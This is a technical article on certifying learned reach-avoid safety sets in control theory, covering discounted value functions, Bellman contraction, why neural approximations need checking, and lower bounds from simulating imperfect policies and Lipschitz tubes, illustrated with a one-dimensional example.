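# Certifying learned safety sets after training: lower bounds on value functions from imperfect policies and Lipschitz constants

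## Reach-avoid sets, value functions and why a learned one needs checking

Reach-avoid analysis, a part of control theory, finds the set of starting states from which a machine can reach a goal without an accident on the way, even when something outside its control pushes against it. For a system with two or three state variables, a computer can calculate this set on a grid. For a drone in a race or a car in traffic, with ten or more variables, engineers now train a neural network to approximate the set, and the network is sometimes wrong. Certification after training checks the trained result with an argument that holds whether or not the training went well.

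The system moves in discrete time steps, x_{t+1} = f(x_t, u_t, d_t), where the function f, called the dynamics, gives the next state. For a ferry crossing a windy harbour to its berth, the state x is its position, heading and speed. The control input u is the captain's throttle and rudder settings. The disturbance d is the wind and current, which the captain can't control but which stay within a stated bound. A policy π is a rule for choosing a control input from the current state, such as "if the bow drifts left, steer right".

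Two more functions describe the task. The function r(x) is positive exactly when x is in the target set, which contains the states to be reached (here, the berth). The function c(x) is positive exactly when x is in the constraint set, which contains the states allowed on the way (here, water deep enough for the keel). If there are several constraints, c is the smallest of their margins. Both functions are bounded. They are also Lipschitz continuous, which means that their outputs at any two states differ by at most some constant L times the distance between those states.

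The reach-avoid set contains every state from which some policy brings the ferry into the berth in finite time, without touching bottom first, whatever the wind does within its bound. The definition ignores what happens after arrival. At each step, the disturbance (here, the wind) may depend on the control input just chosen, which is a common, pessimistic convention. For example, *Extending and Unifying the Fundamental Tasks of Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Hirsch, Sharpless and colleagues, 2026) lets the disturbance react to present and past control inputs but not to future ones.

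### A function that is positive exactly on the set

Membership is a yes-or-no matter, which is awkward to compute with. The usual move is to look for a function whose sign gives the answer. Li, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiable Reachability Learning Using a New Lipschitz Continuous Value Function*, score a trajectory that stops at time t by its worst moment, with later moments counting for less:

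```
g_γ(t) = min{ γ^t r(x_t),  min over τ = 0,…,t of γ^τ c(x_τ) }

V_γ(x) = max over π, min over disturbance policies φ, sup over t of g_γ(t)
```

The discount factor γ lies strictly between 0 and 1. The true value function V_γ gives the best score that a controller can secure from x against the worst disturbance.

The score is positive exactly when the trajectory is in the target at time t and has satisfied every constraint up to then. Multiplying by γ^t changes the size of each term but not its sign, so for every γ, V_γ is positive exactly on the reach-avoid set.

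Infinitely many positive numbers can have zero as their greatest lower bound, so the worst-case score could be zero even if the ferry always docked. This would happen if the wind could delay the ferry by any number of steps, because the factor γ^t shrinks toward zero as t grows. It can't happen when the dynamics are continuous and the disturbance set is compact (closed and bounded), because a controller that can always win from x can then win within some fixed number of steps. The proof in *Infinite Horizon Reach-Avoid Zero-Sum Games via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Lee and colleagues, 2022) starts from a uniform margin and a finite arrival time of this kind.

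Outside the reach-avoid set, V_γ is at most zero and often exactly zero. For example, a ferry that can float safely forever but can never dock has negative r at every step, but γ^t r(x_t) rises toward zero over time, so its value is zero. The boundary of the set therefore often separates small positive values from zeros, not from negative values, which matters when a network has to learn the function.

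### The Bellman equation

A trajectory can either stop now, scoring min{c(x), r(x)}, or go on, scoring the smaller of c(x) and the discounted value of the next state. Taking the better option gives an equation that V_γ satisfies at every state:

```
V(x) = max_u min_d min{ c(x), max{ r(x), γ V(f(x,u,d)) } }
```

Let B be the operation on the right-hand side, which maps any bounded function V to another bounded function, B[V]. Suppose V₁ and V₂ differ by at most δ everywhere. Then γV₁ and γV₂ differ by at most γδ, and taking a maximum with r, a minimum with c, or a max-min over inputs cannot widen the gap. So B[V₁] and B[V₂] differ by at most γδ, which makes B a contraction. The equation therefore has exactly one bounded solution, V_γ, and applying B repeatedly from any bounded starting guess converges to it. At γ = 0.95, ninety applications cut the initial error a hundredfold.

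The same operator gives a short proof that V_γ is Lipschitz continuous. Let L be the larger of the Lipschitz constants of r and c, and let L_f be the Lipschitz constant of the dynamics in the state, with γL_f < 1. If V has Lipschitz constant L, then for fixed u and d, γV(f(x,u,d)) has Lipschitz constant at most γL_f L, which is less than L. Taking maxima and minima doesn't raise the constant above L, so B[V] also has Lipschitz constant L. If we apply B repeatedly from V = 0, every iterate has Lipschitz constant L, and so does the limit, V_γ. Li and colleagues prove the same result by comparing two trajectories under the same inputs. The gap between them grows by at most a factor of L_f per step, while the discount shrinks it by a factor of γ.

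### A system with one state variable

Li and colleagues illustrate their value function on the system x' = 1.01x + 0.01(u + d), with |u| ≤ 1 and |d| ≤ 0.5, which is small enough to solve by hand. The target is x below −1 and the constraint is x above −2, so r(x) = −(x + 1) and c(x) = x + 2, both clipped at ±10. The controller's best input for moving left is u = −1, and the worst disturbance is d = 0.5. Together they give x' = 1.01x − 0.005, which has a fixed point at 0.5 and increases every distance from it by one percent per step.

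The state therefore needs 111 steps to get below −1 from x = 0, and 273 steps from x = 0.4. If it starts at 0.5 or above, the disturbance can keep it from ever getting below −1. The reach-avoid set runs from −2 to 0.5.

The shape of V_γ near the edge also comes out of this. Arrival time grows with the logarithm of 1/(0.5 − x), and discounting over a logarithmic time produces a power. Apart from the rounding of arrival times to whole steps, V_γ(x) near 0.5 is proportional to (0.5 − x)^p, with p = ln(1/γ) / ln(1.01). Here are p and the value at x = 0, a state well inside the set:

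| γ | p | V_γ(0) | Lipschitz? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.995 | 0.50 | about 0.25 | no, infinite slope at 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 1.01 | about 0.12 | yes |
| 0.95 | 5.2 | about 0.0004 | yes |
| 0.90 | 10.6 | about 0.0000005 | yes |

Here L_f is 1.01, and the changeover at p = 1 happens when γL_f = 1. Without a discount, p is 0 and the function jumps at the edge. Discounting makes the function continuous, but the table also shows a drawback. The sign at x = 0 is right in every row, but in the last row the value is too small for any ordinary network to distinguish from zero.

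A second problem with dropping the discount is that the Bellman equation can then have false solutions. For example, suppose the undiscounted value function is replaced with the constant 0.1 at every x ≥ 0.5. The disturbance can keep the state in that region, so the value is 0.1 both before and after the step, and the undiscounted equation still holds. This false solution is positive at every state above −2. A discount rules it out, because the equation would then require 0.1 = γ × 0.1, which is false for γ < 1.

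### Where discounting stands in 2026

A 2019 paper by Jaime Fisac and colleagues introduced discounting in another form, for pure safety problems. It set the value to (1 − γ)ℓ(x) + γ min{ℓ(x), V(x')}, a weighted average of the present safety margin ℓ(x) and the worst margin still to come, where positive means safe. This update is a contraction, but averaging can flip the sign. With γ = 0.9, a present margin of 10 and a next value of −1, the result is +0.1 even though the state cannot avoid failure. The computed safe set approaches the true one only as γ approaches 1, so training has to raise γ in stages. *λ-Reachability* (2026) and *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still give this averaged equation as the standard background. Li and colleagues avoid the staging because their discount multiplies whole terms, which preserves their signs.

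Later papers also use discounts that preserve the sign. Tabbara, Badr and Sibai (2025), in *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems*, use V_γ and its Bellman operator unchanged for systems without disturbances. El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function*, prove the continuous-time counterpart for the problem of reaching a target. They present the combination of contraction and exact signs as missing from earlier Bellman formulations. That seems fair for continuous time, but Li and colleagues already had both in discrete time. Their result also covers constraints and disturbances, which El-Hajj and colleagues leave to future work. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contains a similar result for systems with random dynamics.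 For a fixed policy, the discounted and undiscounted values of arriving safely are positive on the same states.

*Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2026) corrects for a problem with discounting: the factor γ^T suppresses the value of long routes even when success is very likely. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Contract2Reach*, do without the discount. They divide a fixed time horizon into slices and solve backwards from the end. The equation for each slice combines the later slice, already solved, with weight 1 − β, and the current slice, evaluated a short move away, with weight β. Since β is below 1, each slice has a single solution, and the result converges to the undiscounted value as both step sizes shrink. Their setting has a finite horizon and no disturbance.

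They object that earlier methods learn a value that differs from the original one. (The two papers share an author, Donggun Lee.) V_γ does differ in magnitude, but it has the same sign. An exactly computed V_γ would therefore give the same reach-avoid set, but nobody computes it exactly.

### How a network learns the value function

The traditional method, Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, stores the value function on a grid over the state space and updates it until it converges. With 100 points per axis, two variables need ten thousand grid points and six need a trillion. The drone race studied by Li and colleagues has twelve variables, so it would need 10^24 points. *Cooptimizing Safety and Performance Using Safety Value-Constrained Model Predictive Control* (2026) puts the practical limit at typically fewer than six dimensions. Even below that limit, as Tabbara and colleagues point out, the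 usual solvers do not account for the error the grid introduces, so their output is accurate but not guaranteed.

Li and colleagues instead use max-min DDPG, a two-player version of the reinforcement-learning method Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient in which the players oppose each other. It trains three networks: a policy that picks u from x, a disturbance policy that picks d, and a critic that estimates Q(x, u, d), the value of being in x when the next inputs are u and d. Training alternates between adjusting the policy to raise Q, adjusting the disturbance policy to lower it, and adjusting the critic to reduce the critic loss. This loss is the squared difference between the two sides of the Bellman equation, averaged over sampled states. Feeding the outputs of both policies into the critic gives the learned value function V_θ, and the learned set is the set of states where V_θ is positive.

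The value, policy and adversary networks all change at the same time, and each supplies the training signal for the others. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) calls this the moving-target problem.

### Why a small training loss is not enough

If V_θ satisfied the Bellman equation exactly at every state, it would equal V_γ and need no checking. Training only makes the average error small, which is a weaker condition in several ways.

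If the two sides of the equation differ by at most ε at every state, the contraction property bounds the distance between V_θ and V_γ by ε/(1 − γ), which is 20ε when γ = 0.95. This bound depends on the largest error over all states, but the critic loss is an average over sampled states. A loss of 0.0001 can occur with an error of 1 at one sampled state in ten thousand, and the loss does not measure errors in regions that the sampling missed.

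The discounted value function is also nearly flat near the edge of the reach-avoid set. In the one-dimensional system with γ = 0.95, V_γ lies between 0 and 0.01 from about −0.43 to 0.5, more than a third of the reach-avoid set, and is exactly 0 beyond. A network within 0.01 of V_γ everywhere could therefore leave that whole stretch out of its predicted set, or include every state above 0.5. Discounting gives the equation a unique solution, but a false solution can still come close to satisfying it. The earlier one, with the constant 0.1 at every x ≥ 0.5, violates the discounted equation by only 0.1 − 0.095 = 0.005 on those states, a squared error of 0.000025, even though it misclassifies all of them.

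The adversary can also be too weak. With continuous inputs, no program can compute the max over u and the min over d exactly, so the two policy networks approximate them. If the disturbance network in the small system learns to output zero everywhere, the best the controller can achieve is x' = 1.01x − 0.01, whose balance point is 1 instead of 0.5. A critic trained against this adversary could reach zero training loss with a learned set from −2 to 1, but a real disturbance would keep the system from reaching its target if it started between 0.5 and 1.

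None of these errors is biased towards caution. Jang and Xiao (2026), in *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows*, make this point about networks that must cover many obstacle layouts. The approximation error has no preferred sign, so in rare layouts some unsafe states look safe, with no warning. In Li and colleagues' 2022 experiments on three carts with six state variables, between 85 and 91 percent of simulated runs that started in the learned sets succeeded.

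Summary scores can also hide the damage. Lee and colleagues tested several learning methods on a 40-dimensional system whose true boundary is available almost in closed form. A competing method, MPC-DeepReach, had the best overall overlap, 0.983 out of 1, and only 0.25 percent of the states in its predicted safe set failed. Yet its boundary had the wrong number of curves on 72 of 100 two-dimensional slices, and it had no boundary on 9. Those slices fill a negligible share of a 40-dimensional space, so they barely affect the volume scores. *Contract2Reach* got the number of curves wrong on 27 slices, but had a higher rate of false-safe states (3.04 percent).

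El-Hajj and colleagues list it as an open question whether training converges to the right function for the reach problem. The difficulty is that each Bellman update is a contraction, but an update followed by fitting a network to the result need not be. Li and colleagues report that their own method often settles on a suboptimal solution with a critic loss near zero, and they do not treat the learned set as the reach-avoid set. Training still gives them a policy, probably not the best one, but anyone who has the dynamics f can run it forward from a given state and see where it goes.

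## What a finite simulation of an imperfect policy proves

A trained policy and the dynamics f are enough to check a single starting state. Suppose for now that there is no disturbance, so x_{t+1} = f(x_t, u_t). Start at a state x₀, let the policy π pick the input at every step, and stop after T steps. The number T is the horizon. Each step t of this run has a score g_γ(t), and the best of these scores is a lower bound on the true value function:

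```
V_γ(x₀)  ≥  V^π(x₀)  ≥  V^π_T(x₀)

V^π(x₀)   = sup over all t of g_γ(t), along the run of π
V^π_T(x₀) = max over t = 0,…,T of g_γ(t), along the same run
```

V^π is the policy's value, the score of a run that may go on forever. The first inequality holds because the best policy does at least as well as π, and the second holds because V^π_T is a maximum over fewer moments. The bound follows from the definition of V_γ, but deriving it from the Bellman equation also shows what it depends on.

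### Unrolling the Bellman equation

Without a disturbance, the Bellman equation contains a maximum over u and no minimum over d. A maximum is at least as large as the value at any one input, so putting in u = π(x₀) gives

```
V_γ(x₀) ≥ min{ c(x₀), max{ r(x₀), γ V_γ(x₁) } }
```

Lowering V_γ(x₁) can't raise the right-hand side, so the inequality still holds if we replace V_γ(x₁) with its own lower bound, which contains V_γ(x₂). Repeating this along the run leaves V_γ(x_T) as the only unknown. V_γ(x_T) is at least min{c(x_T), r(x_T)}, the score for stopping there. After we substitute this bound, the only function values on the right-hand side are those of r and c at simulated states.

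To see that this nested expression equals V^π_T, use the rule min{c, max{r, y}} = max{min{c, r}, min{c, y}}. For T = 1 it gives

```
max{ min{c(x₀), r(x₀)},  min{c(x₀), γ c(x₁), γ r(x₁)} }
```

These are the scores for stopping at step 0 and at step 1. Longer runs add one term per step, and letting T grow gives V_γ ≥ V^π.

This argument doesn't require π to be a good policy, and it doesn't use the learned value function V_θ. Li and colleagues rely on this when they certify with a learned policy that they don't assume to be optimal. The argument would work equally well with a sequence of inputs from a human pilot.

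### What the policy costs and what the horizon costs

Take the system x' = 1.01x + 0.01(u + d) again, with d = 0, the target below −1, the constraint above −2 and γ = 0.99. From x = 0, the best input, u = −1, brings the state into the target at step 70, and V_γ(0) is 0.197. A timid policy that always plays u = −0.5 needs 111 steps. Its best score depends on the horizon as follows:

| Horizon T | Best score of the timid policy |
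|---|---|
| 100 | −0.054 |
| 111 | 0.003 |
| 120 | 0.045 |
| 139 | 0.122 |
| 300 | 0.122 |

At T = 100 the run proves nothing, because the state hasn't reached the target yet. From T = 111 on, it proves that 0 is in the reach-avoid set. The score rises until step 139, as the state moves deeper into the target, and then stays constant. The remaining gap between 0.122 and 0.197 comes from the policy, so a longer horizon can't close it.

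A longer horizon T never lowers the bound, since it only adds moments to choose from, but it takes more computing time. *From Global to Local* (Smith, Deglurkar et al., 2026) describes the choice of T as a trade-off between the error from cutting the run short and the computing time the simulations need.

The discount also limits how much a longer run could add, because no moment after T can score more than γ^{T+1} r_max, where r_max is the largest value of r. With γ = 0.95, T = 100 and r_max = 1, that limit is 0.0056. Since membership depends on the sign, a late arrival worth 0.0056 would still determine membership. The same bound helps in choosing T. With r_max = 1, any score of at least 0.01 has to occur within 89 steps at γ = 0.95 and within 458 steps at γ = 0.99.

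Tabbara and colleagues use the logarithm in the other direction, to bound the arrival time from the value. Their method computes a lower bound on the value from a grid instead of from a run, so it doesn't observe an arrival time. But if the bound at the start is v > 0, the accompanying controller reaches the target within ln(v/r*)/ln γ steps, where r* is the largest lower bound on r in any grid cell. Until then, the constraint margin at step τ is at least v/γ^τ.

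### What success and failure imply

If V^π_T(x₀) is positive, the run reached the target without breaking a constraint, so x₀ is in the reach-avoid set. This conclusion applies only to x₀, in the model f without disturbance.

A failed run is much weaker evidence, because it shows only that this policy fails from that state, and another policy may still succeed. For example, the timid policy uses u = −0.5, which puts the system's balance point at 0.5. From 0.6, the state therefore drifts to the right forever and never reaches the target. But u = −1 moves the balance point to 1, and the state then reaches the target from 0.6 at step 162.

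If the run breaks a constraint before reaching the target, all its scores are zero or negative, including those after step T, so the policy's value is at most zero. If the run has neither reached the target nor broken a constraint by step T, the policy might still succeed later, so the run doesn't refute it.

Comparing the run with the learned value function gives these cases:

| The run from x₀ | Network positive: V_θ(x₀) > 0 | Network not positive: V_θ(x₀) ≤ 0 |
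|---|---|---|
| arrives safely | x₀ is in the set, and the network has the right sign | x₀ is in the set, and the network wrongly leaves it out |
| breaks a constraint before arriving | the network overrates this policy; x₀ is undecided | the policy fails; x₀ is undecided |
| does neither within T steps | undecided | undecided |

The same asymmetry holds for values as for signs. If V^π_T(x₀) is greater than V_θ(x₀), then so is V_γ(x₀), and the network is provably too low at x₀. If V^π_T(x₀) is smaller, the network could be too high or too low, because the true value can lie anywhere above the bound. Proving that the network is too high takes an upper bound on V_γ, which has to account for every policy.

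A run can fail even when the network underestimates the value of the starting state. Let γ = 0.99, and suppose the network outputs 0.05 at the start 0.6. The timid policy's best score from there is negative at every horizon, and its value is 0. But V_γ(0.6) is 0.078, so the network's output is too low. The run does show that V_θ overestimates the value of the learned policy. Since training fits the critic to that policy's inputs, this mismatch is a useful sign of bad training, but it doesn't prove anything about the state.

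In practice, certification leaves false positives uncertified but doesn't show that they are false. It can also add safe states that the network wrongly rejected. Li and colleagues describe their certified set as part of the learned set, but the inequality doesn't require this, and testing only the states where V_θ is positive misses those additional states.

### Staying safe has no finite witness

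All this depends on the task having an end. Now drop the target and ask only that the system never break a constraint. The natural value of a policy is its smallest margin over all time, A^π(x₀) = inf over t of c(x_t), and the true avoid value A(x₀) is the best that any policy achieves. The policy inequality still holds, but the one for the horizon turns around:

```
A(x₀)  ≥  A^π(x₀)  ≤  min over t = 0,…,T of c(x_t)
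```

The minimum over the first T steps can't increase as T grows, so it's an upper bound on the policy's value. We can no longer chain the two inequalities, so a run without violations proves nothing about A(x₀).

In the one-dimensional system, a simulation can stay safe for many steps even when no policy can keep the state safe forever. Let the constraint be x < 2, with no lower limit on x, and let a constant disturbance d = 0.5 push the state to the right. From 0.6, with the controller pushing left as hard as it can (u = −1), the state follows x_t = 0.5 + 0.1 × 1.01^t. After 200 steps it is at 1.23, with a margin of 0.77. It still crosses 2 at step 273, and no other policy could keep it below 2 because no input pushes harder to the left than u = −1.

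No finite horizon is long enough to catch every such case. A run that starts at 0.51 reaches a violation at step 504, and one that starts at 0.501 reaches it at step 735, while a state that starts at exactly 0.5 stays there forever. *Safety on the Fly* (Knoedler, So et al., 2024) correctly states that a finite run with no violation guarantees safety under the same policy for at least the length of the horizon.

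### Why discounting makes it worse

Discounting preserves the sign of the value function in reach-avoid problems. Tabbara and colleagues show why it fails for avoid problems, where the discounted value would be the best achievable infimum of γ^t c(x_t). Since c is bounded, γ^t c(x_t) goes to zero along every run, so the infimum is never positive, and it is exactly zero for a run that stays safe forever. The discounted avoid value is therefore zero on the whole safe set and negative outside it, so no sound lower bound can be positive anywhere.

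States where the reach-avoid value is exactly zero lie outside the set, so a test for positive values correctly rejects them. With avoidance alone, the states with value zero are in the set to be certified. A network would have to distinguish zero from slightly negative values, which a small approximation error makes impossible.

El-Hajj and colleagues remark that the avoid version of their discounted reaching problem is "entirely analogous". This is true of the contraction proof and of the value function's signs on a finite horizon, but not of its signs on an infinite horizon. There, a value of zero means that a state cannot reach the target in the reaching problem, but that it can stay safe forever in the avoid problem. States that cannot stay safe are distinguished only by having a negative value instead of zero.

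Tabbara and colleagues remove the discount for avoid problems by setting γ = 1. The update is then no longer a contraction, but their grid method still terminates because each update takes its value from a finite list and the bounds never increase.

### Sums of rewards and their tail

Ordinary reinforcement learning scores a run by the discounted sum of its rewards, which never allows the run to stop and keep its best moment. A lower bound from T steps must therefore allow for the worst possible future. If r_min is the lowest reward per step, the policy's discounted sum J^π satisfies

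```
J^π(x₀) ≥ (sum over t = 0,…,T−1 of γ^t × reward at step t) + γ^T r_min / (1 − γ)
```

With γ = 0.95, T = 100 and r_min = −1, the last term is −0.118. This is a minor correction for estimating performance, because the sum can be as large as 20 if rewards go up to 1. At T = 200, the last term shrinks to −0.0007.

The difference of 0.118 matters for safety. *Value Functions are Control Barrier Functions* (2023) gives a reward of 1 for each safe step and ends the episode with a reward of 0 at a failure. A state that can stay safe forever is then worth 1/(1 − γ), and one that fails within H steps is worth at most (1 − γ^H)/(1 − γ). Any threshold between these two values separates the two kinds of state. For γ = 0.95 and H = 100, the values are 20 and 19.88, which differ by the same 0.118 as before. If a learned value function can be off by ε in either direction, 2ε must be less than this gap,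 so the function has to be accurate to within 0.059 on a scale of 20.

The scheme also needs an H long enough for every doomed state to fail within H steps. The one-dimensional system has no such H, because doomed states near 0.5 can take arbitrarily long to fail. Even the state at 0.6, which fails at step 273, has a value within about 0.00002 of a safe state's value.

### Barrier functions from a policy's value

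The literature on control barrier functions also uses the inequality between a policy's value and the best value. A control barrier function marks a safe set by its sign. At each state in the set, some permitted input must keep the function's value from decreasing faster than a limit that falls to zero at the set's edge. A controller that always chooses such an input keeps the system in the set. A set is called control invariant if some controller can keep the system in it forever.

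Control barrier functions are hard to find when the inputs have limits. *How to Train Your Neural Control Barrier Function* (So, Serlin and colleagues, 2023) proves that the undiscounted avoid value A^π of any policy π is one. A^π is the worst margin still to come, which can't get worse while the system follows π, so the input π(x) always meets the control barrier condition. A bad policy therefore gives a safe set that is small but still valid. Using the resulting safety filter as the next policy and repeating the procedure can then enlarge the set. On a task with two quadcopters and a moving obstacle, two rounds left 90 percent fewer unsafe states than the next best method.

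But computing A^π requires an infinite run, so they train a network to approximate it, which brings back the problems of a learned value function. They add a discount of the averaging kind to exclude false solutions. This discount breaks the barrier condition, but they reduce it to zero during training. They stress that the trained network gives no safety guarantee without verification.

Knoedler and colleagues simulate the policy for T seconds instead of using the network, and they ignore the rest of the run. They prove that the truncated value is a valid barrier function if, from every state it classifies as safe, the worst moment of the infinite run comes before T. A policy that always brings the system to a safe resting state in bounded time meets this condition. They compare truncating the run to model predictive control, where engineers often omit the terminal constraint that the theory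 requires and still get good results with a long horizon.

That may be reasonable engineering, but the condition concerns infinite runs, so a finite simulation can't check it. In the one-dimensional system, the condition fails for every T because some starting states just above 0.5 look safe for longer than T.

Their runs also approximate continuous motion with discrete samples, so the worst moment can fall between two samples. For a vehicle braking at 1 m/s² and sampled every 0.1 seconds, the resulting position error is at most about a millimetre. The error in the gradient is much larger, and their filter uses the gradient to choose inputs, so they fit a smooth curve through the samples.

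### Ending the run in a set the system can hold

A finite run can prove permanent safety if it ends somewhere already known to be safe forever. *Uncertainty Estimators for Robust Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2025) defines a backup set as a control invariant set inside the constraint set, together with a backup controller that keeps the system in it. For a drone, this could be a small region around hovering. One way to build a backup set is to linearise the dynamics at a resting point that feedback can stabilise, and take a level set of an energy-like function that decreases under that feedback.

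To pass the test, the run must then satisfy every constraint for T steps and end in the backup set, where the backup controller takes over. This is a reach-avoid problem with the backup set as the target. As before, a success proves that the state is safe forever, while a failure shows only that the backup policy fails from that state. *Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2021) proves that the states that pass the test form a control invariant set containing the backup set.

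The gain can be large. In the one-dimensional system with the constraint x < 2, suppose an engineer knows only that the set x ≤ 0 is invariant under u = −1. That takes one line to check: from x = 0 the worst disturbance leads to −0.005. Simulating u = −1 against d = 0.5, the worst push at every step, extends the set as follows:

| Horizon T | Proven safe forever |
|---|---|
| 0 | x ≤ 0 |
| 100 | x ≤ 0.315 |
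| 200 | x ≤ 0.432 |
| 400 | x ≤ 0.491 |

The true limit is 0.5, and the start at 0.6 never passes. A longer horizon helps here, as it does for reaching, because a run that has entered the backup set can stay in it. The resulting set is generally smaller than the largest control invariant set, called the viability kernel. *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2021) presents backup sets as a tractable way to approximate this kernel from inside.

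Safety filters use the test in two ways. According to the comparison in *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026), backup control barrier functions treat the recovered states as a safe set and restrict the inputs accordingly. Model predictive shielding and gatekeeper instead simulate a candidate plan that follows the ordinary controller for a while and then the backup, and they switch to the backup if the plan fails the test. *Designing Control Barrier Functions Using a Dynamic Backup Policy* (2025) also uses the smallest margin up to T and a terminal condition at T, on the grounds that infinite horizons are numerically intractable.

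The weak point is the first invariant set, which So and colleagues say is itself difficult to compute. I expect this to be manageable for a drone that can hover or a car that can stop, but a fixed-wing aircraft has no resting state, and a parked car is safe only if other cars avoid it.

### Reaching a target and staying there

In reach-avoid analysis, a ferry that hits its berth at full speed counts as a success. Chenevert, Li and colleagues (2024) measured how much this matters in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Reach-Avoid-Stay Problems*, using policies trained for an air taxi with 18 state variables and for a tractor that has to stay beside a moving harvester. The plain reach-avoid policy reached the target safely in 98.9 percent of the taxi runs and all of the tractor runs. But it stayed there in none of the taxi runs and only 73.5 percent of the tractor runs, because it had learned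 to arrive as fast as possible and couldn't brake in time.

The remedy first learns the part of the target in which the system can remain forever, then solves a reach-avoid problem with that part as the new target. The zero-value trap arises between these steps because the discounted function H for staying is zero on that part and negative elsewhere, so using H as a reward gives the system no incentive to arrive early or at all. The remedy replaces H with H_g, which equals H where H is negative and the original target function r(x) everywhere else. H_g is positive exactly where the system can stay. The final controller uses the reaching policy until H_g turns positive, then switches to the staying policy. It completed 93.0 percent of the taxi runs and 99.3 percent of the tractor runs.

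The theory gives the exact set if training makes no errors. With errors, the switch depends on whether a network's output is zero or slightly negative, and Chenevert and colleagues warn that errors in H grow in the second step. H_g also jumps from just below zero to the value of r at the edge of the new target, so it isn't Lipschitz. A certificate that needs a Lipschitz constant for the target function would need a different function for the same set.

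They also report that the learned sets are 95.8 and 99.4 percent accurate, based on 2,000 runs of 500 steps for each system. These figures measure agreement with the learned policy's simulated runs. A run that stays in the target for 500 steps may still leave it later, and a failed run from outside the learned set doesn't show that its starting state belongs outside.

Smith and colleagues handle the problem more simply. When their drone reaches the target, they switch to a separate model-based controller meant to keep it there. Their reach-avoid certificate covers only the flight up to that point, so a guarantee that the drone stays in the target would need a separate proof.

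### Coming back instead of staying

A set can also be safe without being invariant. Suppose that from every state in a set S, some run returns to S within a time τ and breaks no constraint on the way. Joining such runs end to end keeps the system safe forever, even though it may leave S repeatedly. Each run is finite, so a simulation can check it without knowing an invariant set beforehand.

*Recurrent Control Barrier Functions* (Liu and Mallada, 2025) builds a method on this idea. Its safety theorem requires that every state in S have an input signal that keeps bringing the system back to S within τ, and that S contain no state from which every input leads to failure within τ. As stated, these conditions are too weak for systems with a choice of inputs, because the input that brings the system back may differ from the one that avoids failure. Suppose a ferry in a strong current can return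 to S only by crossing a shoal, and its only other route is a long channel that ends on rocks. If the channel takes longer than τ, both conditions hold, yet the ferry runs aground whatever the captain does. Checking the constraints along the same run that returns to S closes this gap, which doesn't arise in systems without control inputs.

It did not show up in their experiment, a pursuit problem with three state variables, τ = 1 second and 3,000 sampled inputs per grid cell. They used a standard Hamilton-Jacobi solution on the finest grid as the reference. Their method covered all of the unsafe volume at each of the four resolutions, while the standard solver found 51 percent of it on the coarsest grid. On the finest grid, their method took 20 seconds and the standard solver took 84. A shorter τ brought the result closer to the true set but took more computing time.

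The drawback of recurrence is that the check must succeed at every state of S, whereas a backup run needs to succeed only from the state in question. S contains infinitely many states, so each simulated run must cover a ball of starting states around its own. Liu and Mallada extend the result of a run to this ball using the Lipschitz constant of the dynamics, which limits how fast two runs with the same inputs can move apart.

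## Turning one simulation into a bound for a whole neighbourhood

A single simulation can also certify a ball of starting states for reach-avoid problems, even with disturbances. Li and colleagues simulate the learned policy once with the disturbance set to zero. They bound how far a real trajectory can stray from the simulated one, under any disturbance, if it starts nearby and receives the same control inputs. If every state within that distance of the simulated trajectory passes the tests for the target and the constraints, the whole ball of starting states lies in the reach-avoid set.

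### How far a trajectory can stray

The simulated path, or nominal trajectory, starts at the centre of the ball, x̄₀. The real trajectory starts at some x̃₀ within a distance ε_x of the centre and meets disturbances of size at most ε_d:

```
nominal:  x̄_{t+1} = f(x̄_t, ū_t, 0),    ū_t = π(x̄_t)
real:     x̃_{t+1} = f(x̃_t, ū_t, d_t),  ‖d_t‖ ≤ ε_d
```

Both lines contain the same inputs ū_t. These inputs are open-loop, meaning the controller records them along the nominal trajectory and replays them without using the current state.

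The bound needs two Lipschitz constants of the dynamics. L_x limits how much a change in the state can change the next state (this is the constant L_f from before), and L_d does the same for a change in the disturbance. To compare the two next states, go from one to the other in two moves, first changing the state and then the disturbance:

```
‖x̄_{t+1} − x̃_{t+1}‖ ≤ ‖f(x̄_t,ū_t,0) − f(x̃_t,ū_t,0)‖ + ‖f(x̃_t,ū_t,0) − f(x̃_t,ū_t,d_t)‖
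                    ≤ L_x ‖x̄_t − x̃_t‖ + L_d ε_d
```

At each step, then, the old gap grows by a factor of at most L_x, and the disturbance adds at most L_d ε_d. Starting from a gap of ε_x and repeating this t times gives the radius

```
Δ_t = L_x^t ε_x + L_d ε_d (1 + L_x + … + L_x^{t−1})
```

The balls of radius Δ_t around the nominal states x̄_t form a tube that contains every real trajectory. The first term comes from the initial offset from the centre, and the second from the accumulated effect of the disturbance. If L_x is above 1, both terms grow exponentially. If L_x is exactly 1, the radius grows by the same amount at every step. If L_x is below 1, the radius never exceeds the larger of ε_x and L_d ε_d/(1 − L_x).

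### From the tube to the value function

The next step is to replace r and c at each nominal state with the lowest values they could take anywhere in the ball around it. If L_r and L_c are the Lipschitz constants of r and c, then every state in the ball at step t satisfies

```
r(x) ≥ ř_t = r(x̄_t) − L_r Δ_t
c(x) ≥ č_t = c(x̄_t) − L_c Δ_t
```

Putting these lowered values into the score from the definition of V_γ gives the certified lower bound:

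```
V̌(x̄₀, T) = max over t = 0,…,T of  min{ γ^t ř_t,  min over τ = 0,…,t of γ^τ č_τ }

V̌(x̄₀, T) ≤ V_γ(x₀)   for every x₀ within ε_x of x̄₀
```

The inequality needs an argument, because a list of replayed inputs is not a policy in the sense used in the definition of V_γ. The inputs depend on the time and not on the state. Unrolling the Bellman equation, as in the case without disturbance, takes care of this, because ū_t can replace the maximum over u at whatever state the trajectory has reached by step t. The minimum over d stays in place, and after T steps this gives

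```
V_γ(x₀) ≥ min over d₀,…,d_{T−1} of  max over t of g_γ(t)
        ≥ max over t of  min over d₀,…,d_{T−1} of g_γ(t)
        ≥ V̌(x̄₀, T)
```

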